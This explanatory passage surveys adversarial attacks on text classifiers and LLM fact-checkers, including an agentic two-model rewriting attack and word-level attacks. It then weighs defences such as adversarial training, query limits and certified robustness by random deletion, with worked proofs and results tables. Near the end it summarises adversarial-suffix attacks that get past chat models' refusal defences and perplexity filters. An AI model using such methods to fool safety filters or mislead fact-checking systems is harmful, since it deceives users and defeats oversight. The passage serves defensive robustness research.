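Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, attacked systems that look up evidence before labeling a claim true or false. A rewrite can mislead such a system by making it find the wrong evidence or misread the right evidence. The attacker can't tell which happened, because the only feedback is the label.

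The attack again divides the work between language models. One rewrites the claim, and another revises the rewriter's instructions after each failure. The attack can send up to ten queries per claim. A successful rewrite must also pass two automatic similarity checks and a check by GPT-4o that the core assertion is unchanged. A smaller model checks that the rewrite reads well.

The researchers used 500 political statements of one or two sentences, averaging about 100 characters. In three of the systems, a language model judges evidence from a web search. ClaimBuster is older and finds evidence by matching words. The word-level attacks in the comparison were TextFooler, CLARE, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. TextBugger and DeepWordBug also misspell words.

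| System | Accuracy before | Best word-level attack | Rewriting without revised instructions | Full rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

On the three modern systems, rewriting succeeded on 20% to 40% of the claims, compared with at most 3.9% for the word-level attacks. But the word-level attacks need probabilities, which these systems don't provide. Bethany and colleagues therefore ran those attacks on a surrogate, a version of RoBERTa trained on similar statements, and tested the resulting texts on the real systems. Each word-level attack also had only ten queries. A 100-character claim has about 17 words, so TextFooler would use up its queries before it had finished ranking the words.

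The paper argues that rewriting whole sentences accounts for most of the gap, because the attack did well even without revised instructions. But that version also had direct access to the victim systems, so its results show only how much the revisions add. Separating the effects of rewriting and access would require testing a label-only word-level attack, such as LBA or PivotAttack, on the same systems.

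Some successes may also be due to chance. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and the attack had up to ten chances per claim to get a wrong one. Bethany and colleagues don't report how often the systems would change their answer if given the original claim ten times.

For the ClaimBuster figure, the researchers treated "not enough information" as a wrong answer, so a rewrite counted as a success even if it only stopped the system from finding evidence.

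It is also unclear how many of the rewrites kept their meaning. Three people helped set the similarity thresholds by judging 200 pairs of claims, but nobody judged the rewrites that succeeded. Those rewrites used words such as "might", "some" and "reportedly" more often than the originals. Such words weaken a claim, and a weaker claim can be true when the original is false. About 85% of the statements in the collection were false, so this could account for many of the successes.

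Successful rewrites were also longer and harder to read. When Bethany and colleagues had a language model simplify the rewrites before the systems judged them, the attack's success rate fell to 10.6% on ICL, 20.8% on Verifact and 10.4% on Perplexity. If the simplifier removed the added hedges, it may have restored the original claim rather than made the rewritten one easier to understand. The test also doesn't measure how well an attacker could do after learning about the simplifier.

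### From short claims to whole documents

The label-only rewriting attacks need few queries partly because their inputs are short. Rewriting a one-sentence claim changes the victim model's whole input, except any evidence it retrieves. In a 30-sentence article, rewriting one sentence changes about 3% of the text, and the attacker has to find a sentence that affects the model's output. If a language model writes five versions of each sentence, there are 150 to test, three times TREPAT's query limit.

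An attacker could avoid this choice by rewriting the whole article at once, but the model could then drop a qualification or invent a detail in any sentence. If it makes a serious mistake in 2% of the sentences it rewrites, a 30-sentence article has a 45% chance of containing at least one. Rewriting only a few sentences reduces this risk, and TREPAT's full version reduces it further by keeping only some of the changes within each sentence.

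Fluent writing makes such mistakes harder to notice. When BERT-Attack changes a sentence about the *Guardian* so that it calls the newspaper "the forward", readers can see that something is wrong. But an invented date in a well-written sentence looks like any other date, so readers have to compare the sentence with the original to find the mistake.

Rewriting fragments separately also makes it hard to keep a document consistent. TREPAT's language model receives only the fragment it is rephrasing, so it can change "committee" to "panel" in one paragraph and leave it unchanged in the next. DIPPER receives the neighbouring sentences too, but it doesn't use the victim's output to choose between paraphrases. None of these studies combined the two methods or asked readers to look for contradictions between distant parts of a document.

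The longest texts in these experiments were BODEGA's news articles. A 5,000-word report has about 250 sentences. Five rewrites of each sentence would make 1,250 rewrites, and 50 queries would be enough to test 4% of them one at a time. Ranking the sentences first, as TextBugger does, would take another 250 queries.

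## Defences and provable limits on what a few edits can do

Most defences work best against the kinds of attack they were designed to stop. A few come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for a limited number of edits, and rewriting a whole passage usually takes far more edits than that.

### Training on attacked texts

In adversarial training, the defender attacks their own model, adds the altered texts to the training set with their original labels, and retrains the model. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on five models that classify sentiment in Bangla. BAE, the most effective attack they tested, succeeded up to 54.2% of the time. Training on altered texts from all the attack families together lowered the success rate of every attack.

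In that test the models had already seen examples of each family. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextShield*, warn that the variety of a retrained model's training examples limits its robustness, so an unfamiliar attack can still fool it. This happened with Jia and Liang's retrained question-answering system.

Generating adversarial training examples takes many queries when the texts are long. TextFooler uses an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review, so attacking a training set of 22,500 reviews once would take about 26 million. The altered texts may also no longer match their original labels, as with many of BAE's reviews, and a model trained on them may learn to ignore words that change the opinion.

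Another approach is to give all the synonyms of a word the same vector, so that swapping them has no effect. The model then can't distinguish those words even where they differ, and the method doesn't protect against inserted words.

### Cleaning the input

TextShield tries to repair attacked text without changing the classifier. For each input, it uses four gradient-based methods to measure how strongly each word affects the classifier's output. A detector then predicts from the pattern of these scores whether someone has tampered with the text. If so, TextShield replaces the most influential words with their most frequent synonyms and classifies the text again. This might turn "spotless performance" back into "perfect performance", since attackers often have to use rarer words.

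Shen and colleagues trained the detector on 2,000 successful attacks per class and an equal number of ordinary texts. They tested it on attacks it had not seen in training, and report results as good as or better than those of earlier defences. The defence requires several extra gradient calculations on every input, and a false alarm alters an honest writer's text. Substituting synonyms also can't repair an inserted sentence or a changed date.

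A language model could instead rephrase every input before classification, like the simplifier that cut the success of the two-agent rewriting attack by up to 65%. This requires an extra language-model call per text, and the rephrasing can introduce mistakes.

### Comparing and limiting queries

Word-level attacks send many nearly identical texts, which a service could look for. It could split each incoming text into overlapping runs of five words and compare them with those in recent inputs. Deleting a word from the middle of a 200-word review leaves 191 of its 196 runs intact. In a 20-word sentence, the same deletion leaves only 11 of 16, so attacks on longer texts should be easier to spot.

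To detect an attack by looking for series of similar inputs, a service would have to store recent inputs and compare them across accounts, since an attacker can open several. This check would also flag honest users who revise a draft or repost a message. Rewriting attacks are harder to detect this way because each version shares fewer runs of words with the last.

Limiting the number of queries is a simpler defence. A limit of 50 stops an attack that has to rank several hundred words first. But an attacker with ten accounts gets 500 queries, about as many as TextFooler needs to fool BERT on half of the IMDB reviews. A limit also can't stop attacks that need very few queries, such as the one by Bethany and colleagues, which uses ten per claim, or attacks prepared on a surrogate model. Withholding the victim model's probabilities also makes attacks harder, but honest users lose them too.

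### A guarantee from random deletion

None of these defences rules out a better attack. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) prove that no attack can succeed with fewer than a certain number of edits, even if the attacker knows everything about the model and has unlimited computing power. They developed the method for malware detection, where attackers edit bytes, but it works the same way on words.

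The defended model makes many copies of the input and deletes each word of each copy with probability p. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the defended model outputs the most common label. Let μ be the probability that a random copy gets that label.

Now suppose an attacker turns the text x into x′ with r edits, each of which replaces, inserts or deletes one word. To compare the votes, imagine making one copy of each text together. The two copies keep or lose the same words wherever the texts agree. Each edit gets its own coin, which comes up "delete" with probability p:

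- If the edit replaced a word, the coin decides the fate of both the old word in x and the new one in x′.
- If it inserted or deleted a word, the coin decides the fate of that word in whichever text contains it.

Each copy on its own still follows the original rule. With probability p^r, all r coins come up "delete" and the two copies are identical.

The copy of x′ can get a different label only if the copy of x does or if the two copies differ. The first has probability 1 − μ and the second at most 1 − p^r. The winning label's vote share on x′, written μ′, therefore satisfies

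μ′ ≥ 1 − (1 − μ) − (1 − p^r) = μ + p^r − 1

The label keeps its majority if this is more than 1/2, which means

p^r > 3/2 − μ

For p = 0.9 and μ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.51. Since 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478, the guarantee covers six edits. After six edits the label still has at least 52% of the vote, but after seven the bound falls to 47%. (The paper's own proof matches up deletions through the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, and reaches the same bound.)

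The bound is much higher if the attacker can only delete words. A random copy of x has lost the same r words the attacker deleted with probability p^r, and it is then indistinguishable from a copy of x′. The wrong votes on such copies are among the wrong votes for x, so p^r × (1 − μ′) ≤ 1 − μ. The majority vote stays the same as long as p^r > 2(1 − μ), which allows up to 37 deletions in this example. If the attacker can only insert words, the guarantee still covers six insertions.

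In practice, the defender has to estimate μ from a sample. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), which brought the method to text classification, uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate its vote share. Each guarantee then holds with at least 95% confidence. *CERT-ED* also trains the classifier on texts with words missing, because an ordinary classifier performs poorly on them.

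### What length changes

The formula doesn't include the text's length. Even a unanimous vote can't guarantee protection against more than 6 edits at p = 0.9, 13 at p = 0.95 or 68 at p = 0.99. Six edits are 30% of a 20-word sentence but less than 1% of a 709-word article. In the RS-Del paper, the median guarantees for malicious software equal the limits for these values of p. At p = 0.995, the median was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of a file.

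A defender who wants a guarantee against more edits must delete more words, and a longer text can help. Suppose a text contains k words that each reveal the label, and the classifier is right whenever at least one of them survives. The vote share is then 1 − p^k. At p = 0.9, two such words give a share of only 0.19, while 44 give 0.99 and therefore a guarantee against six edits. At p = 0.99, it takes 459 such words to reach the same share, but the guarantee rises to 66 edits. In both cases, the text needs about seven such words for each edit covered by the guarantee. If their number grows in proportion to the text's length, the number of edits covered can too, as long as the defender raises p to match.

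The CERT-ED experiments show how far this holds for real texts. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered texts and the median number of edits guaranteed not to change the prediction.

| Test set | Average words | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 38 | 91.7%, 3 edits | 87.8%, 3 edits | 25.1%, 0 edits |
| SpamAssassin (spam emails) | 228 | 97.8%, 6 edits | 97.8%, 10 edits | 84.2%, 25 edits |
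| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 88.3%, 2 edits | 85.6%, 3 edits | 68.0%, 6 edits |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 98.3%, 6 edits | 96.1%, 10 edits | 86.9%, 19 edits |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 93.2%, 5 edits | 92.1%, 8 edits | 85.8%, 16 edits |

With 99% of words removed, about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word news item contain no words, and accuracy falls to that of guessing among four topics. Spam emails keep about two words on average, yet the model still classifies 84% of them correctly. Accuracy is much lower on film reviews, which are about as long as the emails, so redundancy matters more than length. Huang and colleagues note that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, whereas fake news can usually be recognised from features of the whole text.

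A single deletion rate is a compromise when a test set contains both short and long texts. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore raise the rate with length. For IMDB, their method deletes each word of an n-word review with probability

p(n) = max(0.9, 1 − 23/n)

A review of up to 230 words loses 90% of its words. A 460-word review loses 95%, which still leaves 23 words on average. The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. A second version, AdaptDel+, splits the texts into bands by length and tunes the number of remaining words for each band. This table gives the accuracy on unaltered texts and the mean number of guaranteed edits:

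| Test set | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (five star ratings) | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

Adapting the deletion rate to the text's length helps, but the largest gains come mostly from deleting more. When Huang and colleagues raised the simpler version's minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95%, its average guarantee for spam emails rose to 11.58 edits, with an accuracy of 97.7%. On IMDB, even the best average guarantee is well below the roughly 13 words that TextFooler changes per review, although it would cover the one or two that PivotAttack changes in a Yelp review.

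Each guarantee takes 5,000 model runs, compared with one for an ordinary classification. Each run takes little compute because most of the words have been deleted, and AdaptDel+ needed about 1.8 seconds per IMDB review on one data-centre graphics card.

### Guarantees for other kinds of edits

Earlier guarantees covered only word replacements. Some methods track every combination of permitted synonyms through the network, which Shen and colleagues describe as too computationally demanding for training large language models. RanMASK, a 2023 method, takes a vote like CERT-ED, but it masks random words instead of deleting them. On AG News, with 90% of words masked or deleted, RanMASK's median guarantee was four edits and CERT-ED's was three, perhaps because masks preserve the length of a short text and the positions of its words. CERT-ED did better on the four datasets of longer texts. More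 importantly, RanMASK's guarantee no longer applies if even one word is inserted.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, offer separate guarantees for synonyms, reordering, insertion and deletion. They add a different kind of random noise for each, and measure changes by the positions of words and by distances between word vectors. Their method is well suited to reordering. If it shuffles words within groups of λ, and the top two labels have vote shares a and b, the label is safe as long as the distances that all the words move add up to no more than

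λ × (a − b)

With groups of 50 and shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the total is 45 places, enough for 22 swaps of neighbouring words. Under a six-edit guarantee from random deletion, three such swaps would reach the limit, because each counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

This way of measuring makes deletions hard to certify. If an attacker deletes the first word of a 200-word input, the other 199 words each move one place forward and the gap moves 199 places to the end, for a total of 398 places. The guarantee can never exceed 200. The CERT-ED paper shows that, for any text of more than two words, Text-CRS therefore can't guarantee the label against every possible single deletion. A deletion near the end moves fewer words and might still be covered. Text-CRS's average certified accuracy of 81.7% therefore can't be compared with the edit counts above.

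### Apparent and guaranteed robustness

Random deletion also makes real attacks less successful. TextFooler reduced an undefended RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB to 8.0%, but with CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate, accuracy under attack was 54.0%, far higher than a guarantee of two edits would suggest. But voting also slows the attacker down. Even with only 100 copies per query, TextFooler took an average of 173 seconds per review instead of 12, and Huang and colleagues counted any attack that ran for more than ten minutes as a failure. Every CLARE attack on SatNews ran out of time, so that result shows little about how well the model would resist an attacker with more time.

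Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, found a similar gap for chat models. They tested defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests when an attacker adds a string of tokens. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and the defence. With each of four defences that don't use randomness, including a perplexity filter, the models refused at most 2% of 50 requests. A weak test can make a defence look strong. Against a model with a perplexity filter, the attack succeeded only 8.0% of the time when it ignored the filter, but 88.0% when it targeted the whole system.

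Models with defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the input still refused 62% to 88% of the requests. Chen and colleagues think these figures are too optimistic, because randomness can prevent an attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. They could prove much less robustness. For a GPT-4o-based detector of harmful requests that votes over randomly altered inputs, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens, or one or two words.

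### What the guarantees leave out

A paraphrase can exceed the limit within a single sentence. TREPAT's reworded sentence about food prices takes six edits, and rewriting a 30-sentence article to the same extent would take about 180. With a vote share of 0.99, the defender would have to delete more than 99.6% of the words to guarantee a label against 180 edits, leaving fewer than three words of a 709-word article. Moving a 40-word paragraph can count as 80 edits, even if the meaning hardly changes.

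A guarantee against a set number of edits can also cover edits that ought to change the label. The RS-Del paper gives the example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. A sentiment classifier with a one-edit guarantee for the first sentence must give the second the same label. In fact-checking, where changing one date can make a true claim false, a guarantee for the true claim would force the model to label the false one true. Guarantees that cover only synonym swaps avoid some of these cases but need a reliable synonym list. Counting edits makes more sense when the label depends on the whole text, as in spam filtering or recognising a hyperpartisan style.

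A proof that a few edits can't change a label doesn't show that the label is correct, because a confident mistake can be as stable as a correct answer. These proofs also apply only to classifiers that choose from a fixed set of labels. They don't cover models that write free text, or fact-checking systems whose evidence changes when someone rewords the claim.
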